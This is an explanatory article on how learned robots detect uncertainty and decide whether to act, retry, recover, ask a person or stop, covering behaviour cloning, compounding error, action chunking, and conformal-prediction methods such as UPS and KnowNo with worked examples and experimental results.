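# Robots that recover, retry or ask humans for help under uncertainty

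## How learned robots get into trouble

A learned robot moves according to a model trained on recorded data, whereas an older industrial robot follows rules that a programmer wrote for each situation. In laboratories, learned robots clear tables, make sandwiches and hang up shirts, but they fail fairly often. An instruction can be read two ways, a grasp slips, or the counter holds something that no training example covered. Research on retrying, recovery and asking for help covers how a robot can detect that something is wrong, which response fits, and when a problem justifies interrupting a person.

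### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these robots learn by imitation. A person performs the task through the robot, a computer records it, and a model learns to produce the same actions in the same situations. Usually the person steers the robot's arms directly, which is called teleoperation. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed system of this kind built for under $20,000. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy the movement. Fifty times a second, the system stores images from four cameras and the joint positions of all four arms. The leaders' positions are the actions the model learns to imitate.

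The robot's policy, the function that maps what it senses to its next actions, is then trained by ordinary supervised learning. It learns to predict what the operator did next from the images and joint positions, a method known in this field as behaviour cloning. With about 50 demonstrations per task, or some ten minutes of recording, the robot learned jobs such as slotting in a battery and opening a condiment cup, with success rates of 80 to 90%.

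A robot that should follow many different instructions needs a policy that takes language as well. Researchers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs actions, making it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) divides VLAs into two families. Some produce actions as a string of discrete tokens, each with a probability, just as a language model produces words. Software then translates the tokens into movement. Others have a separate component that generates the movement by diffusion.

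Diffusion policies start from random numbers. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the computer draws a block of noise with the same dimensions as a motion. A neural network, guided by the current camera images, then removes a little of the noise at a time until a usable motion remains. Ten steps took a tenth of a second on one graphics card. A flow policy gets from noise to motion by following a learned velocity field, which typically takes fewer steps, according to *VINE* (2026). *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes both as a = G(s, z), where s is the current state, z the random noise and a the resulting action. A second draw of z in the same state can therefore give a different motion.

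Diffusion policies can learn more than one way to do a task, which is useful because people do the same thing in different ways. In Chi and colleagues' example, a robot has to push a T-shaped block from below and can go round it on the left or the right. A model that predicted the average of the two routes would run into the block. A diffusion policy learns both routes and commits to one in each run. It is less clear how much of this variety survives in practice. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found little of it in the diffusion policies they trained.

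Nearly every large robot policy now outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted at once. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before the policy takes in new images, and in the plain version of the method it moves without visual correction during that time. If a bowl slips at the start of a chunk, the policy doesn't detect it until the end. However, chunking greatly improves success rates. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured success rates of 68.9% for policies that predict one action at a time and 89.2% for chunked ones. On Tool Hang, a harder simulated task, the rates were 28.0% and 75.2%.

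Learned robots get into trouble partly because of how people demonstrate tasks. People who demonstrated how to open a drawer paused for several steps at the handle before pulling. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that picks one action from one image gives some probability to waiting and some to moving at every step, and it departs from what the person did. A policy that predicts a chunk of several actions at once can include the whole pause in one chunk.

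Many systems place a second model above the motor policy. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues) uses a vision-language model as a planner that turns the user's request and the camera images into a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A vision-language-action model (VLA) then turns the command into action chunks. The planner runs again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks, while the VLA runs much more often. To train both models, Shi and colleagues cut teleoperated demonstrations into skills that mostly last one to three seconds.

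*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to "put the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The planner, a language model that proposes next steps in words, has to pick a bowl and name the steps, while the motor policy has to get the gripper to the rim, close it and carry the bowl to the microwave.

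### Why small errors grow

Behaviour cloning trains the policy only on situations that the demonstrator got into. Suppose the person who demonstrated the bowl task brought the gripper down over the rim nearly every time, and the policy now stops a centimetre too far to the left. The next image shows a gripper position that appears in few or no demonstrations, so the next prediction is worse, the gripper moves further off, and the image after that is even less familiar. This process is called compounding error, and it takes the robot away from in-distribution states, which are situations that resemble the training data.

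Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the problem its classical form. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the probability that the policy picks a wrong action, measured on the states that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. The total cost J of the policy π then exceeds that of the expert π* by at most T²ε:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

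The square comes from two factors of T. The chance of a first mistake during the run is at most Tε, and after it the robot may be in unfamiliar states where it gets every remaining step wrong, up to T of them. A ten-second movement at 50 actions a second has 500 steps. With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the chance of a mistake during the movement is about 5%, and 5% of 500 gives 25 expected bad steps. A movement twice as long gives 100. If the robot recovered from each mistake immediately, the ten-second movement would have 0.05 expected bad steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost does grow this way in some problems.

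Researchers disagree about whether the gap between a real robot's performance and the expert's grows with the square of the task length, T. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that the growth can be linear if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their proof assumes a deterministic expert, one policy shared across all time steps, and a model flexible enough to represent the expert. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with rewards put on a common scale, their clones fell no further behind the expert on long runs than on short ones.

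Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such guarantees do not carry over to robot control. The guarantees depend on a very strict match with the expert, close to picking the identical action, and a learned policy will practically never hit a continuous number such as a joint angle exactly. They prove that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. In their simulation of such a system, plain cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and using chunks of four or eight actions did better still. In the long run, all of these policies did worse than sending no command at all.

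That system was built as a worst case. Lazzati and colleagues derive a milder rate for arms that receive target positions, as Zhao's do: roughly the square of the task length again, divided by k when the policy predicts chunks of k actions. Zhao and colleagues had attributed the benefit of chunks to fewer decisions, since a policy that decides once every k steps has k times fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation with a policy that decides at every step but works from an image several steps old. It reached 94.0% on Libero-90, above the chunked policy. Their explanation is that an older image was taken when less error had built up, so it is closer to the demonstrations. On Tool Hang, the same approach reached only 51.6%, against 75.2% for chunks. They attribute the rest of the chunks' benefit to an averaging effect, because a chunked policy learns to predict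 each action from many different delays.

Chunks slow the drift but do not teach the policy how to recover from it. More demonstrations of the usual kind add little, because skilled operators seldom make mistakes and so seldom show how to correct them. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite policies that get a T-shirt onto a hanger only about 75% of the time after more than 5,000 demonstrations. They also found recovery behaviour in just 3.68% of the episodes they studied in DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations.

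Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the missing states by letting the policy make its own mistakes. An engineer trains a first policy on the expert's demonstrations and runs it. The expert then labels each state that the policy got into with the action he or she would have taken there. The labelled states join the dataset, the engineer trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If a policy trained like this has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, the bound becomes

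J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Say the expert needs ten steps to put a wrong move right. Then u is about 10, and the ten-second movement has at most half an expected bad step where it had 25. If the wrong move breaks the bowl, u can be as large as T and the advantage is gone. The value of expert labels thus depends on whether mistakes in the task can be undone.

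The first DAgger experiments used video games, and in one of them a planning program supplied the labels, so no person had to. Labelling is harder for a person with a pair of leader arms, and Zhao and colleagues call it time-consuming and unnatural with a teleoperation interface. An easier method is to add random noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration, so that the data contain small errors and their corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that this can replace repeated queries to the expert. However, Zhao and colleagues mention that the noise can ruin demonstrations of fine work.

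### Three kinds of trouble

Compounding error arises in the motor policy, but the bowl task can go wrong before the arm moves, because the instruction does not specify which bowl to use. The user probably means the plastic one, and the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire. The policy might still move the wrong bowl without making any motor errors.

Suppose the robot has chosen the plastic bowl. It reaches for the rim as in the demonstrations and closes its fingers, but the bowl slides out, even though nothing about the scene is new. The arms that Zhao and colleagues used are accurate to 5 to 8 millimetres, and an error of millimetres can make fine manipulation fail, so some grasps will miss even when the policy picks a sensible motion.

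Another problem, as Karli and colleagues point out, is that VLAs perform worse with new objects, changed layouts or unfamiliar physical conditions. If every microwave in the training data had a handle and the robot must open one with a push button, the policy still produces an action chunk, because it produces one for any image. The gripper may well close on the place where a handle would be.

These cases involve two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge or data, as with the push-button door, and demonstrations on such doors would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety or randomness in the outcome. The slipping bowl is an example, because some grasps will slip no matter how many demonstrations the policy has learned from.

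The ambiguous instruction is aleatoric too, at least for the planner. When people say "the bowl" in front of two bowls, some mean one and some mean the other, and more recorded requests would only show how often people mean each. Asking the user one question resolves the ambiguity, so a robot may still be able to use new information to remove uncertainty that more training data cannot.

Aleatoric uncertainty can also be harmless. The robot that can pass the T-shaped block on either side has two good options, and a monitor that treated every spread of possible motions as dangerous would stop it unnecessarily. Failing to stop a robot that is about to make a mistake is at least as serious, and this can happen when a model is confident but wrong. Ren and colleagues give this as the main reason not to use a language model's own confidence without adjusting it. They make the adjustment with conformal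 prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to decide which options to keep.

The robot's two levels also fail at different speeds. Karli and colleagues observe that a planner makes a single wrong choice among a few named options, whereas a VLA's errors often build up within a movement, through drift or misalignment. A check before each step can catch the wrong bowl, but the robot has to keep measuring while the arm moves to catch the sliding gripper.

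The robot has six possible responses. It can continue with the present plan if the doubt is small or doesn't affect the result. It can retry the step that just failed, for instance by reaching for the same rim again. It can recover by moving itself or the objects back to a state where the task can continue, such as by setting a tipped bowl upright. It can replan by choosing different steps, such as first moving a cup that blocks the microwave door. It can ask a person for information ("the plastic one or the metal one?") or to take control of the arms for a while. And it can stop in a safe position when any further movement might make things worse.

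## Choosing between acting, retrying, recovering, asking and stopping

A robot that detects a problem must then choose one of the six responses. The choice depends on what caused the problem and on how harmful a wrong move would be compared with a question or a delay.

### Matching the response to the cause

A robot can ask which bowl the user meant, and retrying may succeed if a grasp slipped by chance. But if the robot's policy never learned to open a push-button door, neither asking nor retrying will help, and a person has to take control of its arms or supply new training data.

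Failures also differ in how much the robot has to change before it can continue. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) sorts them into three levels. At the lowest, the robot only has to repeat essentially the same action. At the next, it has to act differently, such as by gripping another point or approaching from another side. At the highest, the failure has changed the state of an object, and the robot must restore the object before continuing. *FLARE* (2026) similarly distinguishes a retry, for an unstable grasp or a small deviation, from a reset, for a toppled cup or a displaced tool. The steps of a reset can also depend on each other. If a coffee capsule is trapped under the machine's lid, for example, the robot has to open the lid first.

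*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) gives some evidence that fixes work mainly on the failures they were meant for. The study compares matched episodes with and without each of four fixes. Letting the robot adjust the position of its base rescued 15 episodes, 11 of which had failed because of navigation or base position. Adjusting the gripper rescued 10, 9 of which had failed during manipulation. Across all four fixes, 29 of the 40 rescued episodes had failed in the way the fix was meant to address.

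A robot has to identify the cause of a failure before it can choose the right response, and its camera may not show that cause. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated thousands of failures and set the cause of each. In one group, an object slipped from the gripper because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or its surface was slippery. A robot with a weak grip needs to squeeze harder, while one holding a heavy object needs to lift it differently. Their best image classifier named the right cause in 55% of cases, while a classifier that read the force and gripper sensors reached 99%. They acknowledge that this gap is partly due to the simulator, whose images never show grip force, weight or friction. Still, the result suggests that a robot should check its force and gripper sensors before it interrupts a person.

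### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the robot fails if it acts alone, C the cost of a failure, q the cost of a question, and r the probability that the robot fails even after help. Acting alone has an expected cost of pC. Asking costs q for certain, plus rC for the failures that remain. The robot should therefore ask when

pC > q + rC, which is the same as p > q/C + r

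Suppose a failure takes ten minutes to clear up, a question takes half a minute, and 2% of helped attempts still fail. The robot should ask for help when its risk of failing without help is above 0.5/10 + 0.02 = 0.07. At a 4% risk, the average delay is 0.4 minutes if the robot acts and 0.7 if it asks, so it should act. At a 20% risk, the average delay from acting rises to 2 minutes while the delay from asking is still 0.7, so it should ask.

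The rule can also be written as p − r > q/C, so a question that takes half a minute is worth asking only if it cuts the risk of failure by more than five percentage points. Questions therefore don't help when the robot lacks a skill. If it has a 90% chance of failing at the push-button door with or without an answer, p − r is zero and no question is worth asking, however short. If a person can open the door by remote control in three minutes, with a 2% risk of failure, the expected loss is 3.2 minutes, compared with 9 if the robot tries. The same comparison works for retrying or checking another sensor, using the time each takes and the risk of failure that remains.

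The threshold is sensitive to how good the help is. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) considers a team of search robots that can either trust their own detections or have a person look through the camera, and it assumes the person is always right. Under that assumption (r = 0), the threshold in the example above drops to 5%. Pathak and Krishna assume a less reliable helper, who identifies the cause of a failure correctly 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and gives a wrong one 5% of the time. In their example, a wrong repair adds a penalty of 10 units and a question adds 3, so the robot should ask only if its own diagnosis has more than a 41% chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a question is 1 unit, the threshold is 18%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

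An irreversible failure makes C much larger. If the bowl might be metal, and a ruined microwave and the danger of fire count as a loss of 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls from 7% to 2.05%. A robot with a 5% risk of failure would then ask before starting the microwave, though it would go ahead with an ordinary task at the same risk. The threshold never falls below r, however large C becomes. Asking still leaves a 2% risk of failure, which brings its expected loss to 20.5 minutes. If leaving the food cold counts as a loss of only five minutes, the robot should stop. But if the user points to the plastic bowl and the remaining risk drops to 0.1%, the expected loss from asking is only 1.5 minutes, so asking is better than stopping.

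All of this requires p to be calibrated, meaning that about 7 in 100 of the steps to which the robot assigns a 7% risk must fail. A robot that estimates a 3% risk when the true risk is 20% will act, with an expected loss of 2 minutes, when asking would have reduced the expected loss to 0.7 minutes.

A model's stated confidence may be a poor source for p. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. When the models diagnosed slipped grasps from images, Qwen2.5-VL always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it chose the option "cannot be determined". Three of the models asked for help in every case, whether the penalty for asking was 1 unit or 10. Pathak and Krishna recommend that engineers stage failures of each kind before deployment and measure how often the robot diagnoses them correctly. This gives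 one policy for each kind of failure, so it can't identify the individual cases where asking is worthwhile. They did not test the larger commercial models, which may do better.

r also needs to be measured, and it depends partly on whether the robot understands the answer. When a scripted helper named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause in 79% of the cases where it asked. When the helper only hinted at the cause, with remarks such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", the figure fell to 54%.

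Help can also be worth more in some places than in others. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot on records of 134 simulated runs. Its model learned to decide whether to ask for help, and to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an operator's intervention would add. They report more efficient exploration and fewer unnecessary requests. Their robot navigates and does not handle objects, but r could vary in the same way between steps of a kitchen task.

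### Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS), a method for telling an ambiguous instruction from a missing skill before the arm moves. The planner of Ren and colleagues also asks about ambiguous instructions, but it assumes that the policy can carry out any option, while UPS checks whether it can.

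The robot first draws K possible motions from its policy, with K = 10 in the experiments. It then predicts their outcomes with a world model, a neural network that takes the current image and a sequence of actions and generates the images that should follow. A single action chunk is too short to show whether a motion will succeed, so the robot alternates between the two models. The policy produces a chunk, the world model predicts the resulting images, and the policy produces its next chunk from the last predicted image. This continues until the motion covers a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing.

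A vision-language model describes each imagined outcome in a sentence, for example "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole." UPS merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above". A second vision-language model assigns each option a probability, given the user's instruction. UPS then keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold so that the kept options include all the correct ones with a chosen probability, here 85%.

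Yuan and colleagues illustrate the result with a block and several holes. Each sample from the policy puts the block in the back left hole, puts it in the back right hole, or fails to insert it.

- For "put the block in the hole in the back left corner", the back left option gets 0.83 and stays in the set alone. The robot executes that motion.
- For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", left gets 0.42 and right gets 0.39. Both stay, and the robot asks which one the user wants. The model rewrites the instruction with the answer and checks the options again.
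- For "put the block in the front left hole", "none of the above" gets 0.87 and stays alone. The robot requests an intervention, and a person steers the arm.

A set can also contain one motion and "none of the above". The robot then asks a question because the set has more than one member. Asking helps when the user's wishes are unclear, but not when the robot's ability is in doubt. UPS has no separate response for retrying or for restoring a fallen object. It also checks only two or three times per task, so if a bowl slips halfway through a motion, UPS can't detect it until the next check.

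The probabilities need some work before calibration. Suppose all ten samples go to the right-hand hole and the user has asked for the dominant-hand side. A model that compares the options directly tends to pick the right-hand hole with high confidence. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list the user's possible intentions θ, estimate how likely each one is under the instruction L, and rate the options y separately for each intention, given the descriptions ℓ:

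P(y | ℓ, L) = Σ_θ P(y | ℓ, θ) P(θ | L)

If the model assigns a 30% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets roughly 30%, because none of the samples suits a left-handed user.

When a person intervenes, the computer records the difference between the person's actions and those the policy would have taken. A small second network, the residual policy, learns to add this correction to the policy's actions. Afterwards, half of the ten samples can use the correction, and the other half come from the old policy alone to preserve what it could already do. This changes the mix of motions, so a new calibration is needed.

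### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on three tasks. In simulation, a robot placed a nut on a peg with the nut's handle to the left or right. In the other two tasks, a real arm put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. They calibrated on 80 instructions for each task and tested on 40. Half the instructions were straightforward ("can you move it to the dirty bin?") and half were ambiguous ("move the cup to a bin").

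The baselines for UPS were the unaided policy and Forewarn, which uses imagined outcomes in the same way but always executes the option the model prefers. Two more baselines also trained a residual policy on human corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches and decides when to step in. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. The table gives success rates in per cent for straightforward and then ambiguous instructions, with 20 trials per figure.

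| Method | Nut (simulated) | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 45 / 25 | 35 / 35 | 30 / 30 |
| EnsembleDAgger with residual policy | 45 / 30 | 40 / 50 | 30 / 35 |
| HG-DAgger with residual policy | 60 / 45 | 50 / 55 | 30 / 40 |
| Forewarn | 65 / 25 | 80 / 50 | 65 / 40 |
| UPS with questions only | 60 / 55 | 85 / 65 | 70 / 55 |
| UPS with questions and residual policy | 70 / 65 | 90 / 80 | 75 / 70 |

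The comparison with Forewarn is the fairest test of the questions. When instructions were ambiguous, the questions raised success by 30 percentage points in simulation and 15 on each real task. When instructions were straightforward, the results differed by one trial in either direction. The comparison with the two DAgger methods is less informative because the underlying policy sees images but receives no instruction, so without steering it reaches the requested bin partly by luck.

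Success rates don't show whether a robot acted wrongly or called for help in the other trials. In Yuan and colleagues' breakdown for the cup task, Forewarn acted wrongly in 8 of the 20 ambiguous trials. UPS with questions acted wrongly in 2 and correctly called for help in 5. After residual training, UPS no longer called for help, but it acted wrongly in 4. These counts are small, but where a wrong action has serious consequences, the version with residual training could be the worse choice even though it succeeded more often.

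Yuan and colleagues report that UPS reached its 85% coverage target, meaning that its set of options included all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. When they had the model reason step by step before rating the options, it either asked almost every time or missed correct options. The evidence on missing skills is limited because only 5 of the 20 straightforward test cases in simulation were beyond the policy's ability, so one mistake among those five changes their coverage by 20 points.

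UPS also took less of people's time, measured as the number of steps under human control divided by the length of the run. On the cup task the rate was 0.06, against 0.10 for HG-DAgger and 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger. On the block task the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26, and in simulation 0.058, 0.20 and 0.27. The measure counts a spoken question as one step, which is far less than the half minute assumed above. Counting a realistic time for each question could erase UPS's narrow lead over HG-DAgger on the block task. But the measure also leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

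The coverage guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the motions would do. If the world model shows the block sliding into the hole when it would in fact catch on the rim, UPS can confidently execute a motion that fails. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success on the nut and block tasks to the world model's difficulty with precise contact.

The guarantee also requires a person to label, for every calibration case, all the options that fit the instruction in each phase, including both bins for "move the cup to a bin". New cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. In the trials on the real arm, Yuan and colleagues drew the test instructions from the same list as the calibration instructions, so those trials don't test UPS on unfamiliar wording.

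## Making a language-model planner ask when an instruction is ambiguous

UPS sets its threshold with conformal prediction, which Ren and colleagues had already applied to a language-model planner in 2023. Their system, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), works only with text. The user picks a success rate, such as 85%, and calibration determines how readily the robot must ask for help to reach it.

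### Planning as a multiple-choice question

KnowNo gives a language model a text prompt that lists the objects the robot can see, the user's instruction and a few examples of possible steps in other scenes. The model then writes four candidate steps that differ in meaning. In the two-bowl example, it might propose putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, putting the metal one in the microwave, or throwing either of them away. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles all five because language models can be biased towards certain positions in a list.

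KnowNo then lists the options as A to E in a second prompt and has the model answer with the letter of the correct one. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, so KnowNo can read off the probabilities of the five letters. In Ren and colleagues' illustration, the plastic bowl gets 0.44, the metal bowl 0.41, and the two options for throwing a bowl away 0.08 and 0.03. KnowNo keeps every option that reaches a threshold, here 0.21. It keeps both bowls, so the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?" If KnowNo had kept only one option, the robot would have carried it out without asking.

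The person answers by choosing among the remaining options. If the correct one is "an option not listed here", the person says what the robot should do instead. If the correct option is no longer among them, the person stops the robot and the attempt counts as a failure. The robot can also phrase its question more naturally. For example, when the remaining options were to put toy peanut butter on the blue plate or the green one, it could ask whether the user likes peanut butter.

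Using single letters may seem roundabout, because a language model can also give a probability for a whole sentence. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(y) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σₖ | σ₁, …, σₖ₋₁)

A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so long sentences tend to get low probabilities whatever they mean. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a step of five tokens gets 0.33 and a step of ten gets 0.11. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same plan, such as "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it". Labelling each plan with a letter and comparing the letters' probabilities avoids both problems, because the letters are all the same length and each stands for a different plan.

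Ren and colleagues compared the two kinds of score in a simulation where a robot arm moves blocks and bowls, with an 85% target for both. When instructions used unusual names for objects, the robot asked for help in 18% of cases with letter probabilities and 32% with sentence probabilities. When instructions were vague about position, it asked in 69% and 82% of cases, respectively. When they were vague about number ("a few blocks"), it asked in 79% of cases with letter probabilities and in every case with sentence probabilities. The options varied most in length in this last group.

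Correcting for length with perplexity, a standard measure that averages over the tokens in a sentence, didn't help. It led to questions in 36%, 88% and 100% of cases. This suggests that length is only part of the problem, and Ren and colleagues think the multiple-choice format also gets more accurate confidence estimates from the model.

### Deriving the threshold

Split conformal prediction sets the threshold by checking the model against cases with known answers. The following recipe and proof are from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

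An engineer collects N scenarios, the calibration set, and labels the correct option in each. The model must not have seen these scenarios in training. Let f(xᵢ)_yᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct option yᵢ in scenario xᵢ. The score of the scenario is

sᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)_yᵢ

A score near 0 means that the model was confident in the correct option, and a score near 1 means that it had almost ruled that option out. Let ε be the error rate the user will accept. The engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the k-th smallest as the cut-off q̂, where

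k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scenario x, the robot keeps every option y whose probability is at least 1 − q̂:

C(x) = {y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂}

C(x) is the prediction set.

The proof that this works is short. The new scenario also has a correct option, and that option has a score s_new, which the robot doesn't know. The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when s_new ≤ q̂. Now assume that the new scenario and the calibration scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistics. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, from smallest to largest. The chance that it ranks among the k smallest is therefore

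P(s_new ≤ q̂) = k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

if there are no ties. Rounding up can push this coverage above the target, but by no more than 1/(N + 1).

The proof does not require the model to be accurate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. But a poor model makes the prediction sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extreme case in which the scores are random noise, and the prediction sets reach the chosen coverage only by including a large random selection of the options. A robot with such a planner would meet its target by asking for help nearly all the time.

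### A worked example

Suppose an engineer has 19 calibration scenarios and accepts an error rate of 20%. In one scenario, which Ren and colleagues use as an illustration, there is an apple and a dirty sponge, and the user says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, which is correct, so the score is 0.44. Say that the 19 scores, once sorted, are

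0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.30, 0.36, 0.44, 0.53, 0.61, 0.70, **0.79**, 0.85, 0.91, 0.96

Here k = ⌈20 × 0.8⌉ = 16. The 16th smallest score is 0.79, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.21. A new score can take any of 20 ranks, and 16 of them put it at or below 0.79, which gives the 80% coverage.

If the user says "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", the model might assign a probability of 0.90 to the plastic bowl, 0.05 to the metal one and at most 0.02 to anything else. Only the plastic bowl reaches the 0.21 threshold, so the robot acts. If the user just says "the bowl", the two bowls get 0.44 and 0.41. Both reach the threshold, so the robot asks.

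A stricter target makes the robot ask more. At 95%, k is 19 and the cut-off is 0.96, so an option needs a probability of only 0.04 to stay in the set. The metal bowl stays in even when the user has clearly said "plastic", and the robot asks an unnecessary question. At 99%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the recipe keeps every option and the robot asks every time. With a 99% target, the robot needs at least 99 calibration scenarios before it can rule anything out.

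### What the percentage means

The 80% in this example is a marginal guarantee, which means it is an average over new scenarios and over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. But the engineer collects only one set and uses its threshold for months. If the 19 scenarios happen to be easy, the threshold will be too strict and the robot will drop the correct option too often.

For a given calibration set, the true coverage follows a known distribution, if the scores have no ties:

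coverage ~ Beta(N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 19 scenarios and ε = 0.2, this is Beta(16, 4). Its mean is 80%, but there is a 13% chance that the coverage is below 70%. Larger calibration sets reduce this spread. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 examples enough for most purposes.

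Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and compensated for the remaining spread in coverage with a dataset-conditional guarantee. They made the threshold lenient enough that coverage would reach the target for 99% of possible calibration sets (δ = 0.01). For a target of 85%, the marginal recipe takes the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. The dataset-conditional version takes the 357th, which amounts to calibrating for an error rate of about 11% to guarantee 15%. The engineer can then use the same threshold for all new scenarios, but the robot asks somewhat more questions.

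Neither guarantee holds separately for each kind of instruction. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right about one group, 90% of the population, and always wrong about the other 10%. It still has 90% coverage. This matters for robots because the rare instructions may be the dangerous ones. Ren and colleagues' kitchen experiment drew equally from seven types of instruction, one of which involved potentially unsafe actions, such as putting a bowl on the stove. That type made up 14% of cases, so with an accepted error rate of 15%, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the guarantee. An engineer can prevent this by calibrating each type separately, but at 400 examples per type, that would take 2,800 labelled scenarios.

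### Tasks with several steps

If a robot has a 95% chance of handling each step of a five-step task correctly, and errors are independent, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To reach 95% for the whole task, it would need about 99% on each step. The steps of a task also aren't exchangeable, because what the robot faces at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two.

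KnowNo avoids both problems by treating the whole task as a single example. A person labels the correct option at every step, and the confidence for the sequence is the lowest confidence that the model gave to a correct option along the way:

f(x)_y = min over t of f(xᵗ)_yᵗ

If the correct options in a three-step task get confidences of 0.92, 0.35 and 0.81, the confidence for the task is the lowest of these, 0.35, and its score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The engineer collects N such scores and finds the cut-off as before. This gives one threshold, which the robot uses at every step.

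The robot can build an ordinary prediction set at each step without seeing future steps, because the lowest confidence in a sequence is above the threshold exactly when every confidence in the sequence is. All the sets built during the task therefore contain the correct option with the chosen probability.

As long as the robot's set of options includes the correct one, the robot either executes it or asks and the person picks it. The scene then develops as it did in the calibration data, where every earlier step was correct. A mistake could take the robot into scenes unlike those in the data, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because the task already counts as failed once the correct option is missing from a set.

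However, the threshold drops as tasks get longer, because the lowest of five confidences is usually lower than one picked at random. The robot then keeps more options at every step, including the easy ones, and asks more questions.

Several options may be acceptable, such as a Coke or a Sprite when a user asks for a soda. For calibration, KnowNo treats the acceptable option with the highest confidence as the correct one, so the set need not contain the others. When a user asked for "something to drink" and there were three drinks on the counter, KnowNo's set contained only the bottled tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking. UPS instead requires the set to contain every correct option. In tasks with several steps, KnowNo's proof also requires the person to pick the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, so Ren and colleagues present the options in ranked order.

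### Experiments with 2023 models

Ren and colleagues ran most of their experiments with PaLM 2-L, a Google language model from 2023. Newer models have long overtaken it, so the help rates below are out of date. For each experiment, they drew 400 calibration scenarios at random from a list of possible scenes, instructions and goals. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks, or roughly 14 and 36 seconds per example. They suggest that a robot could later collect such examples in a user's home, with the user explaining what they meant.

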